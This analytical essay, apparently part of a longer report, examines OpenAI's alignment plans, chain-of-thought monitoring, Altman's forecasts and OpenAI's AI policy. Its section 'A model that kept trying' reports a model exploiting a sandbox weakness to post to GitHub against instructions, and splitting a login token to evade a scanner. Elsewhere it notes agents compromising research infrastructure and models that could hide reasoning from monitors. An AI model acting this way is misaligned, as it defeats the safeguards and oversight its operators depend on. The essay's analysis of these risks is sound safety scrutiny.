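Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, described the state of alignment in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay published on the day OpenAI announced its intern. He distinguishes goal alignment, whether an AI tries to do what someone asks, from value alignment, whether it holds to broad principles when instructions are unclear or conflict. He considers value alignment more important in the long run. A model must keep its values in situations unlike any in its training, whether or not it believes people are watching.

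Developers use two main kinds of alignment training, and he finds a serious weakness in each. In one kind, developers add a reward to reinforcement learning for following a written set of rules, and a judge, usually another AI, checks the model's actions against those rules. This works well on average but can fail in situations the training did not cover. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents respected a ban on manipulating people but took other actions that clearly went against the values they had been taught.

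The other kind draws on what a model has already learned from human writing, for example by training it on texts chosen to encourage good conduct. The resulting habits may not survive later training on very hard objectives. Such training can teach a model motivated reasoning, in which its thoughts still sound well-meaning but justify whatever achieves the goal. Pachocki thought this had probably happened in recent security incidents involving another company's model.

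Since neither kind of training is reliable, developers need to check the trained model. OpenAI's main method is to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working on a problem. OpenAI rewards the model for its final results and tries not to reward or punish the reasoning, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in it. Pachocki wrote that the company hid the chain of thought from users of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, mainly to protect it from such pressure.

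Pachocki gave three reasons why this check is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and software tools, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Finally, they can do more without writing anything down, so a monitor has less to read. He hopes to supplement the method with monitors that examine a model's internal activity directly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, called the essay an excellent warning but found Astra's lack of monitorability alarming.

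Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, reported progress and wrote that GPT-6 Astra was significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. But he concluded that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. With ten months of the original four years left, he did not believe that anyone had met the standard set in 2023.

### Should AI align AI?

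One argument for automating alignment research is that people working unaided on safety will fall behind if AI systems increasingly do the work of making models more capable. Pachocki adds that advances in alignment have tended to come from advances in AI generally, and doubts that people can soon develop a satisfactory theory of how models generalise without help from more powerful AI.

There is now some direct evidence that the approach can work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to correct ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy. Kirchner had also worked on the weak-to-strong experiment. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, tested it for about half an hour on one chip and used the scores to improve it. The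 agents' best methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents from the researchers' ideas did not improve the results.

But existing tests could already measure these faults. Chen and colleagues chose them partly for that reason, and cited an argument by Bowkis and colleagues that automated researchers can be dangerous where people must judge the work and may miss its errors. Aligning a superintelligence is that kind of task. If an agent proposed a flawed method, its supervisors might not notice the flaw, or might not be able to tell whether the agent was mistaken or deceiving them.

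Under the 2023 plan, OpenAI would proceed in small steps, with each trusted system helping to check a slightly stronger one. In the weak-to-strong experiment, which tested a simple version of this approach, intermediate models helped considerably in chess, only slightly on the language questions and not at all in predicting people's preferences. A small error could also pass from each system to the next. Step-by-step alignment may still work with better methods, but the experiment gives little reason to rely on it for human values.

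Another objection is that an automated researcher will probably advance capabilities sooner than alignment. Pachocki acknowledges that current training methods improve easily measured abilities faster than others, and it is easier to measure whether a model solves more problems than whether it would behave well when nobody is watching. OpenAI concedes that it can't assume safety will keep pace. It could reduce the problem by reserving a share of the automated researchers' compute for alignment, though after the 2023 pledge it would need to publish how it calculated the share.

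Pachocki's strongest reason for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is that the world needs defences against dangerous AI built by others. The argument isn't quite circular, though Kahn called it that, because a lab that stopped would still face its rivals' systems. But every lab can use the argument, and each one that acts on it gives the others more to defend against. Pachocki warned against using it as an excuse for recklessness, and favoured combining automated alignment research with a coordinated slowdown.

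That slowdown matters to the plan because of the timing. In November 2026, Pachocki warned that AI could accelerate its own development as soon as 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. If he is right, OpenAI may need the alignment results before it has finished building the researcher meant to produce them.

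## What future do Sam Altman's essays predict?

In four essays published on his own site between September 2024 and June 2025, Altman described the world he expects if OpenAI's research succeeds. He and Pachocki included several of these ideas in the company's June 2026 plan.

### The four essays

Altman (2024), in *The Intelligence Age*, wrote that superintelligence might arrive "in a few thousand days" but could take longer. The phrase allows a wide range of dates. Two thousand days would end in March 2030, while ouchaku (2024), in *Sam Atlman の予測(2024-09-23)*, a Japanese blog post that reproduces the essay, assumed 5,000 days, or about 14 years. Other leaders' forecasts also varied widely. Lockwood's personal website lists Amodei's forecast that superintelligence could arrive as early as 2026 and Hassabis's that AGI would start to emerge between 2030 and 2035.

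Altman attributed AI's progress to deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, which "got predictably better with scale" and which people kept putting more resources into. He expected AI to give everyone a team of virtual experts, and eventually to help people fix the climate and discover all of physics. Governments hardly appear in the essay. His main policy concern was that without enough chips and energy, AI would become a scarce resource that countries fight over and mostly a tool for rich people.

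In "Reflections", from January 2025, Altman (2025) wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" and was beginning to aim for superintelligence. He didn't specify the traditional definition, and a month later he called AGI "a weakly defined term", so the claim is hard to check. He expected superintelligent tools to speed up scientific discovery, which would bring abundance. His remarks on governance were about OpenAI itself. He called his brief removal by the board in 2023 a failure of governance and accepted part of the blame. He also repeated that gradual release was the best way to make AI safe.

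Altman put more emphasis on public policy in *Three Observations* (February 2025). He wrote that by 2035 anyone should be able to command as much intellectual capacity as everyone in 2025 combined. But he doubted that technology would bring equality by itself, and warned that the balance of power between capital and labour "could easily get messed up" and might need early intervention. He also wanted to give individuals more control over AI, because he thought the likely alternative was authoritarian governments using it for mass surveillance.

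In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started". According to Fortune (2026), the futurist Ray Kurzweil helped popularise the word "singularity" with a 2005 book that predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a near-merger of people and computers around 2045. Altman described several feedback loops that would drive the change: AI speeds up AI research, its profits pay for more data centres, and robots may eventually build more robots and chip factories. As this happens, he expects the cost of intelligence to fall towards the cost of electricity. He put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours, so at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour a million queries would use $34 of electricity. He left it to society to decide the "broad bounds" within which users would have a lot of freedom.

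### Capability, resources and value

The claims in *Three Observations* are the easiest to test. Altman wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, chiefly compute and data. On a base-10 scale, each one-point gain in intelligence requires ten times the resources. A developer that raises its spending from $100 million to $1 billion gains one point. Adding another $900 million gains only 0.28 of a point, and gaining a second full point requires raising spending to $10 billion.

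Altman gave no unit of intelligence, so nobody can test his equation exactly as written, but test scores roughly follow it. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) cites research showing that scores rise with the logarithm of the compute a model uses to answer, until they approach the test's maximum. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the paper associates about half of the measured progress with higher spending on running the models. The rest came at constant cost, partly from better algorithms, which Altman's equation leaves out.

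Altman also claimed that the social and economic value of steadily rising intelligence is "super-exponential", meaning that each equal step multiplies value by more than the step before. He concluded that he saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. Invented numbers show the reasoning:

| Resources | Capability (logarithm) | Value if each step multiplies it by 10 | Value if the multiple also grows |
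|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 2 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

If each step multiplies value by ten, value only keeps up with cost, but if the multiple grows from step to step, each round of investment pays better than the last.

OpenAI's results provide a rough test. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster* reported that the company's compute rose from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and a projected 1.9 in 2025, while revenue rose from $2 billion to $6 billion to more than $20 billion. Revenue was therefore about $10 billion per gigawatt each year, which matches the column where value only keeps up with compute. Revenue can leave out much of what users gain or lose, and OpenAI may have bought compute because demand was growing, but these figures contain no sign of super-exponential returns.

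Amodei has suggested a reason why returns might shrink instead. He writes of "marginal returns to intelligence" and gives the analogy of an air force that gains little from more pilots once it has run out of planes. An AI system might design a drug in an hour, but doctors would still need years to test it on patients. Altman expects energy and robots to become abundant too, which would remove some of these limits but would not shorten the drug trials.

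In September 2025, Altman said he wanted to build a factory that could produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week. The factory would add 52 gigawatts a year, about 27 times OpenAI's projected capacity for 2025. Investment on that scale depends heavily on the claim about value.

### Does AI get ten times cheaper every year?

Altman makes a more precise claim about prices, that the cost of using a given level of AI falls "about 10x every 12 months". He cited a drop of about 150 times in the price per token, the unit of text that models process, between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. But Epoch AI, a research organisation, lists GPT-4 at $37.50 per million tokens and GPT-4o at $7.50, which is only five times cheaper. Altman probably meant the smaller GPT-4o mini, which is listed at $0.26, or 144 times cheaper than GPT-4. GPT-4o mini matched GPT-4o on two sets of maths problems,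 but it isn't among the models that Epoch AI lists as equalling GPT-4 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. So whether it offers the same "given level of AI" at a lower price depends on the test.

Later measurements also disagree. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of running whole tests. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a capability-adjusted price index for text and code models.

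| Source | What it measures | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Cheapest price per token for a given score | Up to early 2025 | 9 to 900 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of reaching a given score, for the best-value models | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10 times |
| Zhu | Posted price per token at constant capability, across the market | January 2025 to July 2026 | About 1.7 times, or 40% |

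Much of the gap comes from which models the researchers counted. Epoch AI and Gundlach and colleagues tracked the best-value models, while Zhu included models that are poor value. Gundlach and colleagues also accounted for the extra tokens that newer models produce while reasoning, which helps explain why their estimate is lower than Epoch AI's.

Altman's figure is about right for the cheapest models up to late 2025. The decline was much slower across the wider market, and Zhu found none between January and July 2026. Altman had called the decline "unbelievably stronger" than Moore's law, which he gave as a doubling every 18 months. That is 1.6 times a year, almost the same as Zhu's estimate for the wider market. Zhu also cites Emberson and Roodman's estimate that the cost of completing a task has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Zhu's own data could not establish a decline in that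 cost, but they can't refute the estimate either, because they covered only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier.

Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running the most capable models was rising by 3 to 18 times a year. Customers can buy last year's abilities cheaply, but the newest ones are getting more expensive. This complicates Altman's hope of cheap superintelligence, because superintelligence would begin as the newest and probably the most expensive kind of AI.

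### Why should the change feel gentle?

Altman expects people to get used to each advance quickly and ask for the next. He wrote that in the 2030s they will still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. He compared progress to an exponential curve, which "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". Such a curve grows by the same factor every year, so it looks equally steep from every point.

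That holds only while the growth rate stays constant, and the feedback loops Altman describes would raise it. He imagined AI doing a decade's worth of research in a year, or even a month. Suppose capability now doubles every year and its growth speeds up in step with research. Doing a decade's research in a year would cut the doubling time to about five weeks, and doing it in a month would cut it to three days. Altman points out that people adapted to the surprising progress of 2020 to 2025, but that is weak evidence that they could adapt to changes many times faster.

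In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Mowshowitz thanked Altman for sharing his thinking but accused him of reassuring readers that things will be fine when by default they won't be. A pro-growth commentator asked in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* whether the timeline was too short. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) mocked Altman's essay for presenting AI as "all upside". This criticism is unfair because Altman wrote that whole classes of jobs would go away and that some things would "go really wrong".

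Altman also suggested that developers deal with the dangers in two steps. They should first solve alignment, so that they can "robustly guarantee" that AI systems pursue what people collectively want over the long term. His example of misalignment is the social media feed, which exploits users' short-term preferences at the expense of their long-term ones. Developers should then make superintelligence cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country".

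It makes sense to solve alignment before sharing superintelligence, because distributing a misaligned system would spread the danger along with the benefits. But the company that solved alignment might control superintelligence alone until it chose to share it, and Altman did not explain what would make it do so. Iterative deployment could help, but not if the strongest systems were too dangerous to release or a less careful rival skipped the alignment work. Altman presented this order as a hope rather than a commitment, writing only that the best path "might be something like" it.

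### How have the dated forecasts done?

| Forecast | Year | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The first AI agents "join the workforce" and materially change companies' output | 2025 | Partly right |
| Systems that can figure out novel insights | 2026 | Right, at least in AI research |
| Robots that can do tasks in the real world | 2027 | Not yet testable |

The forecast for 2025 comes from "Reflections". By June of that year Altman was reporting that agents had arrived and could do "real cognitive work". Their effect on companies' output is less clear. Well into 2026 OpenAI's own agents needed help with most research tasks of a few hours, although an agent that needs help can still save time. Altman's February 2025 description of a future software agent was more accurate. He imagined that it could handle tasks of up to a couple of days, but would need a lot of supervision and would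 not have the biggest new ideas. OpenAI defined the research "intern" it announced in September 2026 in very similar terms.

The best evidence for Altman's 2026 prediction is the experiment by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in which agents outperformed experienced alignment researchers. Some of OpenAI's pretraining researchers had also begun using the company's coding agent to develop ideas. Altman predicted only that such systems would likely arrive, so a few good examples are enough to prove him right.

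The robot forecast will be hard to judge even in 2027. Altman wrote that the year "may" bring robots that can do real-world tasks, and factory robots have done such tasks for decades. A fair test would require robots that can do varied work outside a controlled setting.

### What happens to work?

Altman has become less relaxed about the next few years. Fortune (2025) reported that in 2024 he expected most jobs to change more slowly than people think, and that in January 2025 he said "We always find new jobs". In March 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted his warning of "a painful adjustment" in the next few years, although he had said in December that he was "not a long-term jobs doomer". The same article compared his talk of a "forever deflationary world" to a viral essay by Citrini Research, which warned that spiralling deflation could cause economic chaos within 18 months.

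Altman bases his long-term optimism on history, especially the industrial revolution. One objection is that earlier machines replaced particular skills and left people better than machines at others, while an AI that can learn any mental work might take any new jobs too. Altman replies that people are "hard-wired to care about other people" and don't care much about machines. This probably means some work will remain for people, such as caregiving and live performance, but it doesn't show that there will be enough of it or that it will pay well. He also expects the world to grow rich enough to consider new policies, so the outcome would depend on whether governments adopted them.

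### The plan of June 2026

Altman and Pachocki opened their June 2026 plan with electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s. Electric light and pumps first made daily life easier, and wider access then led to uses that were harder to foresee. The comparison keeps the gradual change and wide access of the earlier essays but leaves out their feedback loops. Electricity can't improve itself, whereas Altman and Pachocki expect AI research done by AI to determine the pace of progress within a few years.

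They divided OpenAI's history into phases. It began as a research lab, then became a product company that learned from its users, and was now entering a "third phase", in which its central task was to make advanced AI abundant, affordable, safe and easy to use. They set three goals: to build an automated AI researcher, to accelerate the economy while working to share the gains widely, and to give everyone on Earth a personal AGI. They set no target for economic growth and no date for the personal AGI, so it would be hard to establish that either goal had failed.

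The plan also drops the order Altman had suggested a year earlier, which was to solve alignment before making superintelligence widely available. OpenAI would instead work on alignment, partly with the help of the automated researcher, while spreading AI as widely as possible. The two approaches are compatible if a personal AGI is well short of superintelligence, but the plan doesn't define "personal AGI".

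The clearest change is Altman and Pachocki's statement that "Entirely automating everything is not the future we want". They wrote that such a future would be unfulfilling and dangerous, and that a key long-term role for people would be "deciding what is worth doing". In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman had imagined robots operating an entire supply chain, from mining to manufacturing. Both could happen if people chose the aims and machines did the work, in which case the plan would protect human decisions much more than human jobs.

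Altman and Pachocki's plan also gives governance a larger role than any of the four essays does. They wanted an international organisation that could help the world slow frontier development when necessary, an idea OpenAI developed in its November 2026 call for limits. They also wanted society to build "AI resilience", which they compared to the seatbelts, traffic laws and crash tests that made cars broadly beneficial. Most of those protections came after cars had begun killing people, and societies had decades to add them because no single crash could threaten everyone. A superintelligence might not allow that much time, so the power to slow development matters more to the plan than the comparison with cars suggests.

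## Why did OpenAI stop treating AGI as a single moment?

In March 2025, OpenAI based its safety work on the expectation that AI would progress gradually. It wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it used to expect "a discontinuous moment" when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now expected a series of increasingly useful systems, with the first AGI among them. Three months later, Altman described similarly gradual progress when he called the coming singularity gentle.

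The two views lead to different safety work. If AGI arrives in a jump, earlier systems resemble it too little to reveal much about it, so developers can only practice by treating weak models with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI explained its decision to hold back GPT-2 this way. If progress is continuous, developers learn the most about the next model by watching people use the current one. OpenAI concluded that in such a world "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

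OpenAI gave little evidence for its change of mind beyond observing that models had grown steadily more useful over the years. The new view also suits a company that earns money from its releases. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called iterative deployment "primarily a business case". He thought there was also a safety case for it, but only for now and more or less by coincidence.

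OpenAI's account of its past is also in dispute. According to Nolan, Brundage, who took part in the GPT-2 discussions, wrote on X that none of the company's caution had assumed AGI would arrive suddenly. He pointed out that OpenAI released the model in stages and shared what it learned at each one, much as it says it does today. He worried that the new account would lead staff to dismiss concerns as alarmist and demand overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before delaying a launch. Mowshowitz added that nobody knew in 2019 what GPT-2 would do, so its harmlessness doesn't prove that the caution was a mistake.

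### The five principles

OpenAI drew up five principles to guide its safety work:

- Learning from deployment: OpenAI tests models during training and after release. It also tries to act on a danger before it appears in ordinary use, if necessary by studying it in a secure environment.
- Defence in depth: OpenAI combines several safeguards, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. It trains models to hold safety values and handle conflicting instructions, monitors them after release and protects its systems from intruders.
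- Methods that scale: Safety methods should get better as models get smarter. For example, AI-written critiques already help people notice flaws in a model's answers. OpenAI admits that nobody has proved this approach will work for superintelligence.
- Human control: OpenAI publishes its rules for model behaviour, the Model Spec, and invites comments on them. People must be able to monitor, contain and switch off AI systems, including those that run outside central data centres and can copy themselves.
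- Community effort: OpenAI publishes safety research, shares its tests, funds outside work and helps government institutes evaluate models.

Most of these principles would make just as much sense if AGI came suddenly. The exception is learning from deployment, which depends on continuous progress. Robert Trager, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that the method works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are minor. He wasn't convinced that OpenAI's successive systems would differ so little.

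Defence in depth depends on the safeguards failing for different reasons. Suppose each of four safeguards misses one dangerous action in ten. If the misses are independent, one dangerous action in 10,000 gets past all four. If the same skill defeats every safeguard, one in ten gets through. Mowshowitz expected very capable models to be closer to the second case, and advised counting the extra layers as at most one additional chance.

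### Crossing a threshold in small steps

Risk can rise much faster than capability, which weakens OpenAI's inference that steady growth in capability gives people a steady opportunity to learn about risk. For example, if an attack on a computer network takes 100 steps that must all succeed, an AI agent that succeeds at each step independently with probability *p* completes the attack with probability *p*¹⁰⁰.

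| Success rate per step | Chance of completing the attack | Chance if the agent can retry each failed step once |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 37% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 78% |
| 99% | 37% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 90% | Almost 100% |

Improving the agent's success rate per step from 95% to 99% makes the attack about 60 times more likely to succeed. Testing may not give much warning, since a developer that ran 100 trial attacks with the 95% agent would have a 55% chance of seeing none succeed. Persistence matters even more in this example. Allowing one retry at each step raises that agent's chance from 0.6% to 78%, even though it is no better at each attempt. Real attacks are messier because a failed step may alert the defenders, but the same pattern can appear wherever harm requires a long run of successes.

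Because the curve is still smooth, a developer who measured whole tasks could see the danger coming if it knew which tasks to measure. OpenAI's experience suggests that developers often don't. In OpenAI's November 2026 essay on perplexity, Pachocki gave the logarithm of that measure as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models, which had gained transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. He wrote that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at those levels. He expected more between 0.68 and 0.7, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). Developers can learn from such a forecast that something new is close, but not which danger to prepare for.

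### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case that supports both sides. The company had built a model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI let some staff use the model under monitoring.

During one test, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, the workplace messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions called for posting them to GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results to GitHub. Earlier models had given up instead. In another case, a scanner blocked the model because it detected a login token, so the model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when its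 program ran. Each action could look acceptable by itself, but nobody would have approved the whole sequence.

OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions during long sessions and added a monitor that follows the model's whole sequence of actions and can stop it. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

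This is probably the best evidence for OpenAI's doctrine, because OpenAI learned from a current system while few people were using it. But the case also shows that more persistent systems can fail in new ways that existing tests miss. The lessons came too late for some of OpenAI's other systems. On 20 July, the day it published this account, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

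### Can AI remain a "mere tool"?

Mowshowitz considered the March 2025 document strong given its assumptions, and agreed that releasing models was helpful at the time. He objected to the continuity assumption, arguing that a new model can make existing precautions useless even if progress looks smooth. He thought GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1 might all have been breaks of this kind, and expected the most important ones to come later. He wrote that iterative deployment could be great only if developers used it partly "to figure out when to stop".

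His larger disagreement was with OpenAI's unstated assumption that AI would remain a "mere tool" under human direction. He accepted that developers could in theory design it that way. But people gain an advantage by giving an AI goals of its own and removing the person who slows it down, and their competitors then have to do the same. People could lose control through a series of such choices even if nobody misused AI and every system did what its owner wanted. Gradual progress doesn't protect against this, because each step would seem small and useful at the time.

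OpenAI sorted failures into human misuse, misaligned AI and social disruption. Mowshowitz found this too narrow because OpenAI's examples of disruption, such as inequality and authoritarian states pulling ahead, still assume that some group of people is in charge.

The best defence of OpenAI is that it set human control as a requirement rather than predicting that AI would stay controllable by default. It listed undermining human control as a kind of misalignment. It also warned that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and that the risks of some models might outweigh their benefits. In that case it might restrict a model to trusted users or release only tools the model had made. Also, developers who waited for a complete theory would have less experience with AI when stronger systems arrived.

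This defence answers much of the objection to continuity but not the point about competition, because one company's design goal doesn't bind its customers or rivals. OpenAI's leaders have since moved towards Mowshowitz's view. In September 2026, Pachocki wrote that some agents "will be pursuing their own objectives". *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that on 30 November, Altman and Brockman warned that even a system designed to follow human intentions could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding.

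### The forecasts and two scenarios of November 2025

In *AI progress and recommendations*, published on 6 November 2025, OpenAI applied the idea of gradual change to public policy. It expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was fairly confident of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. It estimated that the cost of a given level of intelligence had been falling 40-fold a year, four times the rate Altman had given that February. Even so, it expected daily life to feel "surprisingly constant" because habits change slowly.

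The 2026 forecast was too cautious. The Erdős result, which disproved a famous conjecture, came about halfway through the year, and few mathematicians would call it very small. The 2028 forecast can't be tested yet, though OpenAI may already have met it.

OpenAI then described two ways AI might develop. In the first, AI is a "normal technology" like the printing press or the internet, society has time to adapt, and ordinary policy works. OpenAI put the AI of that time in this category and wanted most developers and uses to face minimal new regulation. In the second, superintelligence develops and spreads at a speed people have never seen. OpenAI doubted that typical regulation could do much in that case and wanted developers to work closely with the executive branches of several countries, especially on bioterrorism and self-improving AI.

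The scheme's weakness is that OpenAI didn't explain how to tell when the world had moved from one scenario to the other. Seven months later, it seemed to think the move had begun. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* quotes a passage in which OpenAI reported "early signs of recursive self-improvement" and expected problems that existing institutions were not equipped to address. Yet OpenAI's main proposal was a federal law, the kind of tool it had doubted would be enough. The two positions are compatible if the law is meant to give agencies the information and authority to act quickly.

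### What became of the five recommendations?

OpenAI's first recommendation was that frontier labs share safety principles, research and ways to reduce the race between them. The main result so far, the standards body planned with Anthropic and Google, has not yet opened. OpenAI has also proposed perplexity as a common measure, but The Vanguard USA found no report of another developer agreeing to it.

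It also asked for public oversight to match what AI can do, without a "50-state patchwork" of laws. OpenAI has since become more willing to accept state rules. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's summary, OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would write the main protections from California, New York and Illinois into federal law and then override state laws. In September, Lehane endorsed four more California bills and said that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them. Congress had still not passed a national framework by then.

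The recommendation to build an "AI resilience ecosystem" has led mostly to plans. OpenAI wanted an equivalent of the cybersecurity industry, with its software, standards, monitoring and emergency teams. Altman promised in April 2026 to put significant resources from the OpenAI Foundation into resilience, and the June blueprint included a government strategy covering compute, biological defence and cybersecurity. One of the California bills would add a specific protection by requiring gene synthesis companies to follow federal screening standards.

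OpenAI has done the most on reporting and measurement. It has published how much its researchers use agents, how often the agents succeed and how its models' perplexity has changed. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) thanked the company for releasing the perplexity data "at a real cost to itself". But the original recommendation was about AI's effects on the world and gave jobs as the example, and an agent's success rate inside OpenAI is poor evidence of how many people elsewhere have lost work.

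The last recommendation was to let adults use AI on their own terms, within broad limits set by society, and to make it as widely available as electricity or clean water. The goal of a personal AGI for everyone continues this idea. But Altman has written that OpenAI might at times have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience".

### The condition on superintelligence

OpenAI wrote that nobody should deploy a superintelligent system unless they could "robustly align and control" it. Alignment and control are separate requirements, since a system might share people's aims and still be impossible to correct when it makes a mistake.

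OpenAI didn't specify what evidence of robust alignment or control would satisfy the condition, and the condition covered only deployment. A lab could follow it and still let a dangerous system cause harm during testing. The model that escaped its sandbox to post on GitHub, for example, had not been released to the public. OpenAI partly closed this gap in September 2026, when it promised to slow or stop development as well as deployment if it could not sufficiently safeguard a system.

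### Does self-improving AI fit the doctrine?

In some respects, OpenAI's September 2026 statements on recursive self-improvement fit the idea of continuous progress well. OpenAI described agents taking on more research work each month while people still set the priorities. Lehane wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement was "not happening today", but that the evidence showed development was heading that way. Neither statement depends on AGI arriving on a single day.

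The pace of AI progress looks less steady. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"* reports that Pachocki described recent progress that way when OpenAI released GPT-5.5, and that he promised extremely significant improvements in the medium term. In September he expected further "capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude", and Lehane cited a "recent jump in capabilities" to explain why OpenAI now supported bills it had not endorsed before.

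Speed is a more serious problem for the doctrine than uneven progress. Suppose a developer needs a month to notice a fault, build a test for it and retrain the model. If a new generation arrives every six months, the fix is ready in time for the next one. If AI speeds up research so much that a generation arrives every two weeks, two more generations will have arrived by the time the fix is ready, even if each improvement is small. In November, according to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki warned that the acceleration he considered possible from 2027 might outpace work on monitoring and safety.

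OpenAI can therefore still claim that AGI is one point in a series, but it can no longer rely on each release to make the next system safe. In November 2026, it proposed requiring safeguards at each capability threshold, which replaces one decisive moment with several. The proposal also revives part of the approach OpenAI had associated with GPT-2, because developers would have to act before seeing the danger in use.

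## Why does OpenAI want a coalition of democracies to lead in AI?

Capability thresholds restrain only developers who accept them. On 25 July 2024, Altman argued in the *Washington Post* that the future of AI would depend on which governments led in the technology, and he wanted the United States and its allies to lead.

### The 2024 argument

Altman wrote that the world had to choose whether the United States and allied nations would spread AI's benefits widely or authoritarian governments would use AI "to cement and expand their power". Ma quoted his claim that "there is no third option". Altman predicted that if authoritarian governments took the lead, they would keep AI's scientific and medical benefits to themselves, force companies to hand over user data, and develop new ways to spy on people and attack other countries' computers. He cited China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

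To prevent this, he called for a coalition led by the United States. Axios (2024) quoted the four things he thought America had to get right:

- Security: companies and the government should develop defences that stop hackers from stealing model weights and training data.
- Infrastructure: the country should build far more data centres and power plants.
- Commercial diplomacy: the government should clarify its export controls and foreign investment rules, including which chips and training data other countries' data centres may hold.
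- Global norms: the world needs new institutions. One model was the IAEA, and another was ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names and addresses, which the US government set up in 1998.

It is reasonable to fear that a government with few checks on its power would misuse powerful AI. But the claim that there is "no third option" is too strong, because a country can buy from several suppliers or run a free model on its own computers. Elected governments can also use AI to watch their citizens, and a coalition of allies wouldn't prevent that.

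Much of the programme would also help OpenAI. Scott Bade, an analyst at Eurasia Group, said in GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* that Altman wanted to "position the AI sector as a national champion" that deserves subsidies. In *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed* (2024), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, agreed with him on cybersecurity and export controls, but said his article did not address the full problem and wanted Congress to require safe AI.

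### From newspaper article to trade policy

OpenAI turned the argument into policy proposals over the next eight months. In its January 2025 Economic Blueprint, it called AI "a race America can and must win" (OpenAI, 2025). It estimated that $175 billion in global funds was waiting to be invested in AI projects and would flow to Chinese-backed ones if the United States didn't attract it. This leaves out the possibility that some of the money would go to projects backed by neither country.

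OpenAI's *AI in America* (2025) proposed making it easier to export frontier models to allies and harder to export them to adversaries. It also proposed a "Compact for AI", under which allied countries would share capital and supply chains, agree on security standards and compete with China's infrastructure alliances.

The most detailed version is OpenAI's submission to the White House of 13 March 2025. In it, Lehane (2025) proposed keeping the three tiers of the Biden administration's rule on chip exports, with new conditions for membership:

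| Tier | Who belongs | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| I | American allies, and countries that commit to "democratic AI principles" and pose little risk of passing chips on | No national cap on compute; security conditions, including a ban on Chinese equipment |
| II | Countries that have failed to stop controlled chips or technology from reaching Tier III | Stricter security until they qualify for Tier I |
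| III | China and a few countries aligned with it | No access |

Lehane described the first two groups in sales terms. The "total addressable market" was the whole world except China and its few allies, and the "serviceable" part was the countries that preferred to build on "democratic rails". The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the Biden rule, so OpenAI's version never took effect.

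The submission also attacked DeepSeek, the Chinese lab whose R1 model had come close to American ones that January. Lehane warned that the Chinese government could force the company to hand over user data or manipulate its models. The privacy risk applies to people who use DeepSeek's website, which sends their data to the company, but not to those who download the free weights and run them privately. Hidden manipulation could affect both groups, so it is the stronger reason to keep the model out of sensitive systems.

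The Internet Governance Project's *OpenAI's manifesto* (2025) accused OpenAI of trying to cloak protectionism "in democratic garb" and of splitting the world market along Cold War lines. OpenAI does gain when governments ban a competitor that gives its models away. Its warnings could still be true, but its stake in such bans is a reason to want evidence from someone with less to gain.

### How OpenAI for Countries works

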